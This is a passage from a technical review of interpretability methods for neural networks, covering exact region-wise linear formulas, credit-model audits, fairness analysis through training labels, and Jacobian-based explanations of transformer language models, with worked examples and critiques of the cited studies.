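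The boundary features matter most when much of the prediction comes from the constant b, because b depends only on the region. Li and colleagues, whose results for small photographs appear in an earlier section, found a similar pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet50 classified 76.7% of the images correctly with both terms, 5.6% with Wx alone and 58.9% with b alone. For such a network, the decision features leave out most of the reason for the prediction.

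Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on very small networks, with hidden layers of eight and two units. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and its 8,000 training images fell into 78 regions. The other separated coats from pullovers, and its 8,000 training images fell into 23 regions.

The OpenBox paper compares its method with LIME, a widely used method that works on any model. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. LIME was too slow to run on every image, so the comparison used a sample of 600 test images from each pair of classes.

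In the first comparison, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly because it uses the network's own formula. LIME's linear models were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some predicted probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues then measured consistency as the cosine similarity between each image's explanation and that of its nearest neighbour. With OpenBox, the similarity was exactly 1 for about half the images. LIME's similarities were lower throughout.

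A third test set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the predicted probability changed and how many labels flipped. Pixels chosen by OpenBox always had more effect on average than the same number chosen by LIME. The advantage was larger for boots and bags, where most probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1 and gave LIME little variation to fit. OpenBox works with logits, which don't flatten out in this way, and this may explain part of its advantage. Fitting LIME to the logits would be a fairer comparison.

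### Non-negative weights

The zeroing test used a second pair of networks, which Chu and colleagues had trained with sparse, non-negative weights, so raising a pixel's value can never lower either logit. The constraint made the decision features, such as the collar of a coat or the shoulders of a pullover, much easier to recognise, and accuracy on coats and pullovers hardly changed, from 86.8% to 86.7%. The features also helped explain mistakes. For example, the network classified one coat as a pullover because a scattered pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover features.

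These networks had unusually large regions. For boots and bags, one region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images. For coats and pullovers, one region held 7,874, and its formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. A non-negative logistic regression classified only 71% of the full training set correctly, or 78% with the two classes swapped.

The network's two outputs are a likelier explanation for the gap than the one Chu and colleagues suggest. Each output has non-negative weights, but the prediction depends on their difference, whose weights can have either sign. A non-negative logistic regression can count a bright pixel only in favour of one class. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few difficult images so that one linear formula can separate the rest. But 126 images are too few to account for the gap, since the region's formula would still classify at least 88%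 of all 8,000 images correctly. That is also higher than the 84.7% accuracy of their unconstrained logistic regression.

With regions this large, the formula probably remained valid while the test zeroed pixels. The result therefore provides little evidence about networks where a small change to the input leads into another region.

### Recovering the formula from outside

OpenBox requires the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019), Cong, Chu and colleagues recover exact formulas from queries alone by solving equations built from the model's predictions at slightly altered inputs.

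This is possible because the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, which is affine inside a region. In the example network, that difference has three unknowns, two slopes and a constant. Three queries are enough to find them, and a fourth checks whether the points share a region, because the extra equation will almost never hold if they don't. At (3, 1), the slopes are 3 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, and the constant is −0.5. The queries can't recover the separate logit rows, because adding the same function to both logits doesn't change the probabilities.

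A digit image has 784 pixels, so the same calculation takes at least 786 queries. It also requires precise probabilities, so it would fail if the service rounded them to two decimals or returned only the predicted class.

### Aletheia and credit data

Sudjianto and colleagues, some of them at the bank Wells Fargo, built a toolkit called Aletheia for checking ReLU networks. Regulated banks have to show that each variable in a credit model has a sensible effect, for example that a lower credit score raises the predicted risk of default. A reviewer can check this in a linear model by reading the coefficients. Aletheia allows the same check on a ReLU network by listing the coefficients of every region that contains training data.

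Its profile plots show one input at a time. Each region appears as a line segment whose slope is the region's coefficient for that input. Another plot shows all the inputs side by side, with one line per region connecting its coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest reading the coefficients of an input as follows:

- If most are large and have the same sign, the input is important, and its effect is consistently positive or negative if they all agree.
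- If many are large but the signs differ, the effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.
- If most are close to zero, the input is unimportant and could be dropped.

The last rule has the same blind spot as an average, since an input can matter greatly in a few regions.

Aletheia also ranks inputs by a measure called joint importance:

importance of input j = Σ n_r·(w_rj)² / T

Here n_r is the number of training cases in region r, w_rj is the region's coefficient for input j, and T is the sum of the same quantity over all inputs and the constant term. Because every case in a region has the same gradient, this measure ranks the inputs in the same order as the older mean squared sensitivity.

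The most useful output may be the table of regions. It lists each region's number of training cases, their average outcome, and how well the region's formula ranks both its own cases and the full training set. The ranking measure for classifiers is AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a test with two concentric circles of points, the largest region's formula had an AUC of 0.74 on its own 62 cases but 0.50 on the full training set, because no straight line can separate the two circles.

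Sudjianto and colleagues also used real credit data, a set of 9,871 records with 35 variables published by the credit-scoring company FICO. Their network had four hidden layers of 40 units each, and the roughly 7,900 training cases fell into 7,423 of its regions. In 98.2% of these regions, there was only one case or all the cases had the same outcome.

### Why the groups disappear

OpenBox and Aletheia extract the same kind of formula from datasets of similar size, but the number of regions differs enormously:

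| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Training cases | Regions with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots and bags (OpenBox) | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 78 |
| Coats and pullovers (OpenBox) | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 23 |
| Home lending (Aletheia) | 55 | 10 | 6,568 | 62 |
| Wavy curve (Aletheia) | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 |
| Two circles (Aletheia) | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
| FICO (Aletheia) | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

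The number of hidden units makes the most obvious difference. Ten units allow at most 1,024 patterns, so some of 8,000 images must share a pattern. Chu and colleagues use this argument to show that some cases must share a formula. With 160 units the limit is about 10⁴⁸, so the argument no longer applies to a dataset of realistic size.

The number of regions also seems to depend on the number of inputs. It rises steeply with the number of inputs across the last three rows, which use the same architecture. These datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so the comparison isn't clean, but the trend makes sense geometrically. With more inputs, two cases can differ in more ways, and more borders might separate them.

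This undermines the claim that the formulas explain groups of cases. All the cases in a region share one explanation, but most regions in the FICO network contain only one case. The formula for that case is exact, but nobody can check it against similar cases, and the most similar applicant may have a different formula. Sudjianto and colleagues consider single-case regions unreliable and omit them from their side-by-side coefficient plots. The FICO plot therefore covers about 130 regions, which together contain at most about 600 of the 7,900 training cases, so it omits the formulas behind more than nine tenths of the decisions.

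### Merging regions

Sudjianto and colleagues deal with the small regions by merging them. Their algorithm groups regions that are close together and have similar coefficients. It then merges any group with too few cases (they suggest a minimum of 30) into a larger one nearby, and fits a new linear or logistic regression to the cases in each group.

Over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure on the FICO data, the merged models had an average test AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the original networks, and merging left an average of only 1.55 models. In the run shown, a single logistic regression replaced the whole network. The credit data apparently contained little that a linear model couldn't capture. On the two-circles data, where the pattern is nonlinear, merging lowered the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

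The home-lending study used a network with two hidden layers of five units, trained to predict which borrowers would default. It had 62 regions, and 14 of them contained a single case or a single outcome. Merging reduced them to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.8316 to 0.8388:

| Merged group | Cases | Share that defaulted | Most important variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | credit score, loan relative to the home's value |
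| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | whether payments are already late |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | whether the loan predates the financial crisis |

(The data contain about as many defaults as non-defaults because Sudjianto and colleagues balanced them. Only about 1% of the original loans defaulted.)

Higher credit scores lowered the predicted risk, and larger loans relative to the home's value raised it, as lenders would expect. A longer prediction horizon lowered the predicted risk for low-quality loans but raised it for high-quality ones. Sudjianto and colleagues find this consistent with credit theory, because a weak borrower who has kept paying for a long time is less likely to default. Their explanation may well be right, but the result would be stronger evidence for it if they had predicted the change in sign before seeing it.

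A more basic limitation of the merged models as explanations is that they are new models, fitted in the last step to the real outcomes instead of the network's outputs. Their coefficients explain the bank's decisions only if the bank uses the merged models to make those decisions. If it keeps the original network, the coefficients show what a simpler model would have done.

The third group's coefficients could easily reflect chance, because the group has 219 cases, of which about 32 defaulted, and the data have 55 variables. Aletheia can calculate p-values for merged coefficients, but the usual formulas assume that someone fixed the groups before seeing the outcomes. The network learned the groups' borders from those outcomes, so the p-values are probably too small. This resembles the problem with the highlighted brain region in the previous section.

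In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) also start from the observation that exact regions are often specific to one case. They train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate the original, then cluster its activation patterns into a few groups and fit a linear model to each. They use a separate logistic regression to show which inputs determine a case's group. In an idealised setting, they find that using more groups can improve the approximation but makes a small change in the input more likely to move a case into a different group. REALM's explanations are stable and easy to read, but they describe a model fitted to an imitation of the network.

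*Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) keeps the original network and looks for larger regions by grouping images that the same set of linear decision boundaries assigns to the same class. These boundaries separate the classes, whereas activation patterns also change at borders that don't affect the predicted class.

### One formula per case

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, accept that regions will be small. Their method, ReLU Region Reasoning or Re3, computes the exact formula for each case as needed and then summarises the results. They also counted how often test cases fell into regions that had contained no training case. These are some of the results for a health survey used to predict diabetes and for a set of emails labelled as spam or not:

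| Data | Hidden layers (units) | Regions in training | Test cases in the largest region | Test regions absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 (8) | 14 | 66.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Diabetes | 3 (28) | 1,456 | 5.4% | 77 of 1,035 |
| Spam | 1 (8) | 195 | 11.0% | 6 of 139 |
| Spam | 3 (28) | 1,981 | 4.4% | 235 of 507 |

In the deeper spam network, nearly half of the regions that test emails reached had not been reached by any training email, so someone who had reviewed every formula used in training would not have seen the formulas for those regions. On handwritten digits, the networks had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image.

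Barua and colleagues also compared the stability of Re3, LIME and SHAP over 50 runs with different random seeds. Re3 ranked the inputs identically every time because it contains no randomness. The average rank correlation between runs ranged across datasets from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME and from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP. Re3's consistency is an advantage for anyone who has to reproduce an explanation later, but the test doesn't show whether similar cases get similar explanations.

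Re3's feature scores are contributions to the probability, which shrink when the network is confident, as probability gradients do. Its overall feature ranking therefore mostly reflects uncertain cases.

The other detail is how Re3 calculates the distance within which a formula stays valid. It divides the sum entering each unit by the length of that unit's weight vector, which gives the distance in input space only for the first hidden layer. For deeper units, the divisor should be the length of the sum's gradient with respect to the input, as in the radius formula given earlier. Suppose the first layer computes h = max(0, 10x) and the second computes max(0, h − 5). At x = 0.6, Re3's rule gives a safe distance of 0.6, but the second unit switches off at x = 0.5, which is 0.1 away. The published safe ranges for networks with several hidden layers could therefore be too wide.

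### Tracing a decision to the training labels

A network can also be unfair because it learned from biased labels, such as past decisions that wrongly turned people down. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few training labels that, if reversed, would change the prediction for one person. They reverse those labels, retrain the network, and check the new prediction.

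Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so they rank the training cases in two ways and average the rankings. The first uses the fact that a network is linear near any given input as a reason to borrow from linear regression. In a linear regression, the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = Σ zᵢ·tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the label of training case i, and zᵢ depends only on the inputs. Reversing the label of a case with a large zᵢ has a large effect. The network's own local formula motivates this step but is not used in the calculation.

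The second ranking compares activation patterns. It scores each training case by the share of hidden units that are in the same state for that case as for the person in question, giving more weight to later layers. Training cases in the person's region get the highest score, and those in similar regions score almost as high. Because the ranking doesn't require an exact match, it still works when a region has only one member.

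On a German credit dataset, reversing a single training label could change the prediction for 38 of the 182 people tested. The method found such a label for all 38. Choosing labels at random found one for 17 people, and choosing the most similar training cases by ordinary distance found one for 15. On four larger datasets, with up to 0.1% of the labels reversed, the method changed the prediction for 9% to 22% of people, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the two simpler methods.

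A successful search shows that the decision depended on a handful of labels, but someone would have to check the records to establish whether those labels were wrong. Retraining on the original labels with a different random seed is a useful comparison, because a new seed alone can change a borderline prediction.

### Carrying out an audit

These methods suggest a practical order for auditing a network. Suppose the example network scores loan applications. Let y₁ be the score, x₁ the applicant's income and x₂ their existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars.

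The auditor should choose the target and the units before looking at any results. For a classifier, the difference between two logits is usually a better target than a single logit or a probability, for the reasons given earlier. One unit of each input should represent a change of similar practical size. Here one unit is 10,000 dollars for both inputs, which may be a large change in debt for some applicants and a small one for others.

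The next task is to compute the gradient row for a sample of real cases, including some from every group of people the audit is meant to protect:

| Income and debt | Units on | Gradient row | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | h₁, h₂ | (3, −1) | 6 |
| (4, 1) | h₁, h₂ | (3, −1) | 9 |
| (3, 2) | h₁, h₂, h₃ | (4, −3) | 4 |
| (1, 2) | h₂, h₃ | (2, −1) | −2 |

The software is also worth testing. Kutluozen and colleagues checked theirs by forcing every unit to stay on, which makes the network affine. The software then correctly returned one region and a constant Jacobian.

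Next, someone who knows the field should write down the expected sign of each input before seeing the rows. A lender would expect income to raise the score and debt to lower it, and all four rows have these signs. A sample can't rule out exceptions elsewhere, but this network is small enough that we can check every region. The score would rise with debt only if h₂ alone were on, and no input produces that pattern. When a sign is wrong, the auditor should check how many cases it affects and how strongly, because a wrong sign in one tiny region may be noise.

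For a protected attribute that the network receives as an input, the auditor reads its column of the Jacobian across the sample. A small average doesn't show that the attribute has little effect, since positive and negative effects on different people can cancel. Even if the column is zero for everyone in the sample, the network may rely on a proxy, another input that carries similar information. In the earlier case of two inputs that are always equal, a network can ignore one and use the other.

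An auditor can look for proxies by multiplying each row by the typical difference between two groups. If members of one group have incomes 0.4 lower and debts 0.2 higher on average, then at (3, 1) that difference changes the score by 3·(−0.4) − 1·0.2 = −1.4, and income accounts for 1.2 of the drop. This identifies the inputs that lead to different scores for the two groups. Whether a lender may use income this way is a legal and ethical question.

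The report should also state how well the data support each formula. In the sample above, two applicants share a formula and the others each have their own. For a real network, it should give the number of cases in each region, the share of new cases that fall into regions without training data, and the distance to the nearest border. If most regions hold one case, the auditor should present the results as a summary of many separate formulas rather than as the rules of a few groups.

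Finally, the auditor should change real inputs and rerun the network. Suppose the applicant at (3, 1) takes on another 10,000 dollars of debt, which raises x₂ from 1 to 2. The gradient row predicts that the score will fall by 1. It actually falls by 2, from 6 to 4, because the change crosses the border of h₃ described earlier. The sign check gave the right direction, but an applicant relying on the predicted size would have expected only half the actual drop.

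For yes/no inputs, even the direction can be missing from the derivative. Let a be a protected attribute coded as 0 or 1, and suppose a network contains the term

5·ReLU(a − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(a − 0.6)

This term raises the output by a full point when a changes from 0 to 1. The slope is 0 at both values because the whole change happens between 0.4 and 0.6, so a derivative audit would find no sensitivity for anyone. Such a term could arise by accident, since the training data contain no values between 0 and 1 and therefore don't constrain the slope there. Switching the attribute and rerunning the network reveals the effect.

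Categories with more than two values need the same treatment. If a network has a separate 0/1 input for each region of the country, moving an applicant to another region means setting one input to 0 and another to 1. Other inputs may have to change too, because an applicant with a new job will usually also have a different income and length of employment. The auditor should make these changes for every case in the sample and report how many decisions change, in which direction, and for which groups.

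## Transformers and other networks that are not piecewise linear

Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Some of their operations are nonlinear in every region of the input space, so the Jacobian changes from one input to the next and no region has a single affine formula. A backward pass still computes the Jacobian, but multiplying it by the input no longer gives the output, even in a network without biases, and a different matrix is needed for that. Researchers have built explanation methods on both matrices and on the average of the Jacobian over many inputs.

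### Where the curvature comes from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The transformer's layers then update the vector at each position. Attention moves information between positions, and feedforward networks process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

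The feedforward networks usually have smooth activations instead of ReLUs. A common one is Swish, x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Far from zero it looks much like a ReLU, but its slope is not constant on any interval. For example, the slope is 1.091 at x = 2 and 1.095 at x = 2.1.

The layer normalisation or RMSNorm in most transformers is also not piecewise linear. Unlike batch normalisation, whose statistics are frozen after training, it computes its statistics from the current input. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4) that is about 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result, whereas a linear map would double the output.

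Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from different positions. The weights come from applying softmax to similarity scores. Both the scores and the values depend on the input, so the output contains products of functions of the input. Suppose a position attends to two tokens, the first with score x and value x, and the second with score 0 and value 0. The weight on the first token is e^x/(e^x + 1), which equals σ(x), so the output is x·σ(x), the Swish function.

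The methods that depend on linear regions therefore don't apply to these networks. The Jacobian doesn't stay constant within any radius, and there are no regions to count or list. Finite differences can still be used to check the Jacobian, but only with small steps. Smooth activations have no corners, so the software no longer has to choose a slope at one.

### The derivative and the matrix that reproduces the output

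In a ReLU network without biases, the output is Wx, so one matrix shows both how to get the output from the input and how the output responds to a small change. For Swish, these are two different numbers:

| | ReLU at x = 2 | Swish at x = 2 | Swish at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Factor that reproduces it (output divided by x) | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Slope | 1 | 1.091 | −0.091 |

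The factor is σ(x). The slope, by the product rule, is

σ(x) + x·σ(x)·(1 − σ(x))

At x = 2, the derivative is 0.881 + 0.210. The first term is the effect of x with the sigmoid held fixed, and the second is the effect of x through the sigmoid. In the attention example, 0.881 is the token's attention weight, and 0.210 comes from the increase in that weight as x rises.

Only the slope predicts how the output changes with x. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.1093. The slope predicts an increase of 0.1091, while the factor predicts 0.0881. At x = −2, raising x lowers the output, so the factor has the wrong sign.

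Normalisation makes the two matrices differ more. At (3, 4), holding the divisor fixed gives a matrix with 0.283 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which reproduces the output when multiplied by the input. The true Jacobian has rows (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102). Multiplying it by (3, 4) gives zero, apart from rounding, because lengthening the vector doesn't change the normalised result. Gradient times input would therefore assign this layer's input a total attribution of zero, even though the output depends only on that input.

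### The detached Jacobian

The idea of interpreting a network through the matrix that reproduces its output comes from image denoising. In 2019, Mohan and colleagues removed the biases from ReLU denoising networks, so that the Jacobian at a noisy image, multiplied by that image, gives the cleaned image. Each row of the Jacobian is then a filter that shows how the network weights the noisy pixels to produce one clean pixel. Batch normalisation needed a small change, so their version has no bias and treats the variance as a constant during differentiation.

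Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies the same trick to transformers. Many open language models have no biases in their linear layers, and each of their nonlinear operations can take the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden computes the prediction as usual, then differentiates while holding A(x) at the values it had for that text:

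- In normalisation, the divisor is constant.
- In the activations, the nonlinear factor is constant, such as the σ(x) in Swish.
- In attention, the softmax weights are constant, and only the values vary.

The result is the detached Jacobian, named after the software command that makes differentiation treat a number as a constant. It consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's matrix by its embedding and adding up the results gives the model's final vector:

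y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ

Golden tested this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on several other model families. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result far from the output. Computing the matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 seconds on the largest Qwen model.

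The tiny error confirms that the code is right, but it is little evidence of whether the matrices explain the model. The error is tiny because of the algebra, and other choices of what to hold fixed would reproduce the output just as well. For example, Llama's feedforward layers multiply the Swish of one number by another number. If the first number is a = 2 and the second is c = 3, the output is 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.28.

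| Method | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of c |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Swish(a) fixed, as Golden does | 0 | 1.762 |
| Hold σ(a) and c fixed | 2.642 | 0 |
| True derivative | 3.272 | 1.762 |

The first two rows both reproduce the output, but the first attributes all of it to c and the second attributes all of it to a. The true derivative shows that the output is sensitive to both. Attention has the same ambiguity. If the softmax weights are held fixed, a word gets no credit for directing the model's attention to another word, although that may be its main role in the sentence.

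The detached Jacobian therefore splits an output into contributions rather than measuring its sensitivity, as gradient times input does for a ReLU network without biases. Golden states that it holds only at the input where it was computed, and warns that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away. The title of Golden's earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), suggested that it holds more widely, and the published paper uses the term "pointwise linear" instead.

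Golden argues that the neighbourhood of an input matters less for language models, because real inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, never nearby points. This is a reasonable defence, but replacing a token also changes the attention weights, divisors and activation factors throughout the text, so the matrices computed for the original text can't predict the effect of the replacement either.

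### Low rank and steering

Golden finds that the matrices are close to rank 1, as measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For comparison, the matrix of the two-input example network from the earlier sections has a stable rank of 14/10.61 ≈ 1.3 at (3, 1). Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in a Qwen 3 model and 1.06 in a Llama 3 model, although each matrix has thousands of rows and columns.

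A stable rank near 1 means that one direction is much stronger than any other, but the others may still matter. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01.

The strongest directions often correspond to recognisable words. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". The input directions of its matrices decode to tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to the text. The output directions decode to candidates such as "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, readable words appear only in the later layers, where general words about bridges come before the predicted "only".

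Golden also used the matrices to change what a model writes. He computed the detached Jacobian up to a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated sentence, and mixed the result into that layer. The model then continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. He takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real concepts, but he presents it as a pilot with one example from each of three models.

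A simpler explanation is that applying the matrix may amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector, which is an established way to steer a model. A matrix close to rank 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of one fixed vector, as in the earlier discussion of modified backward rules. Comparing the two methods directly would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

### Scoring tokens with true derivatives

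Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the true derivative and use it to score how strongly each token influences a prediction. Let y be the model's final vector, after the last normalisation, and let J_t be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. Computing all of J_t would take thousands of backward passes, so they choose a single direction v and define

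influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

A token's score is the length of the gradient of v·y with respect to that token's embedding. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens in the text. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

The choice of v determines what the scores explain. Let U be the matrix that turns y into logits, with one row per vocabulary token.

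Semantic Scope sets v to the row of U for a chosen token, so v·y is that token's logit. It is the 2013 class gradient applied to text, with one gradient length per input token instead of one maximum per pixel. In one example with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it linked the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope is for the whole set of next-token probabilities. The natural measure of change here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because zero is its minimum, its gradient at the original input is zero, so a first-order score would be zero for every token. The second-order term is not. For a small step δ in a token's embedding, the divergence is about

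½ δᵀJ_tᵀFJ_tδ, where F = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

and p is the list of probabilities. Fisher Scope takes v to be the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which a small change to y alters the probabilities most.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, F simplifies to p₁p₂(u₁ − u₂)(u₁ − u₂)ᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ are the rows of U. The eigenvector points along u₁ − u₂, so Fisher Scope measures the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits, which is the target recommended earlier for classifiers.

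Temperature Scope sets v to y divided by its length, so v·y is the length of y. Scaling y up multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident. For example, doubling logits of 2 and 1 raises the first probability from 0.73 to 0.88. RMSNorm alone would give every y the same length. The length varies only because the last normalisation layer then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight.

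### How well the scores predict removals

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by removal on six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. One task was to predict the last word of a story passage, and the other was to predict the last word of an English translation from German. For 1,000 passages per task, they replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The baselines were gradient times input and integrated gradients. These are four of the twelve results, where a larger fall is better:

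| Model and task | Random | Better baseline | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly outperformed the better baseline in ten of the twelve settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients clearly did better in the setting in the last row.

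A Scope won in ten of the twelve settings, but the average advantage in those wins ranged from 0.03 to 0.16, which is small next to the gap between any of these methods and random removal. Liu and colleagues also picked the best of three Scopes and the better of two baselines from the same results they then tested. Fisher Scope won in six settings and Temperature Scope in four, so a user who has to choose one in advance should expect a smaller advantage.

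The choice of replacement matters here too, as it did for the breast scans. With a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all twelve settings, including the one that integrated gradients had won. This may be because integrated gradients used an all-zero baseline, which matches removal by zeros but not by padding. On the smallest Gemma model, the methods differed little from one another with padding. They all scored between 0.80 and 1.04 depending on the task, compared with 0.63 and 0.85 for random removal.

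Fisher and Temperature Scope do surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct word and the test measures only that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. Another possibility is that single logits are a poor target, for the reasons given earlier.

The scores share the limits of any first-order method. They have no sign, so they don't show whether a token made a word more or less likely. A small step in an embedding doesn't usually lead to another word, so the derivative describes a change that no user can make. The removal tests suggest that the derivative is still a useful guide to larger changes, but in important cases it is safer to replace the word and rerun the model. Liu and colleagues also warn about attention sinks, early tokens that attract a lot of attention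 regardless of their content and can get high scores as a result.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use derivatives to read what a language model is computing partway through. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, differentiate the final vectors with respect to the vectors at a middle layer, instead of the input embeddings. They then average this Jacobian over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions where the second is the same as the first or later:

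J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the position of the affected output. To read a middle-layer vector, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the final normalisation and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

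A saliency map needs the derivative at one particular input. Gurnee and colleagues instead average out what is specific to each text, because the derivative for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it is making of the concept in that text.

Suppose a direction in the middle layer raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten texts. In only one of them, which asks how many legs the animal has, it also raises the score of "eight" by 4. The derivative for that text correctly measures the sensitivity, but it ranks the answer, "eight", above the concept that led to it. The lens averages the derivatives over all ten texts, which gives 1 for "spider" and 0.4 for "eight", so it ranks "spider" first.

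However, J_ℓ isn't the Jacobian at any input, so it can't show which words in a prompt led to a prediction, and it only approximates what the remaining layers do.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed linear map can be a good approximation. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that a 32-dimensional linear model almost perfectly reproduced how strongly GPT-2-large's output responds to changes at each layer, on tasks such as detecting toxicity and irony. But that linear model applies within a given context, whereas the lens uses the same matrix for every context.

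### Testing the lens

Two older methods also turn middle layers into words. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens fits a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts that required an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered that concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives.

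The tuned lens, which is a regression, predicted the next token best, and the Jacobian lens, which is a derivative, predicted it worst. This illustrates how the two methods differ. If a vector representing spiders usually leads to the answer "eight", a regression learns to predict "eight" from that vector. A derivative measures only how a small change in the vector affects the output, so it is less likely to give the answer before the network has computed it.

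They also intervened on the model, because a readable word doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. The lens assigns each token a direction in the middle layer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how much of the vector lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions, these swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

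The "spider" direction might simply contain some of the direction for "8". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

Swaps were less reliable when many different questions depended on the same concept. Replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens.

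Another experiment shows that the readout alone isn't enough to determine whether a word affects the output. The models read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the models kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap.

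### Replications and open problems

Others have reproduced parts of this on open models. The article *J-Space* (2026) applies to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B a Jacobian lens fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows nothing related until after layer 26. This is one example, and the article does not intervene on the model.

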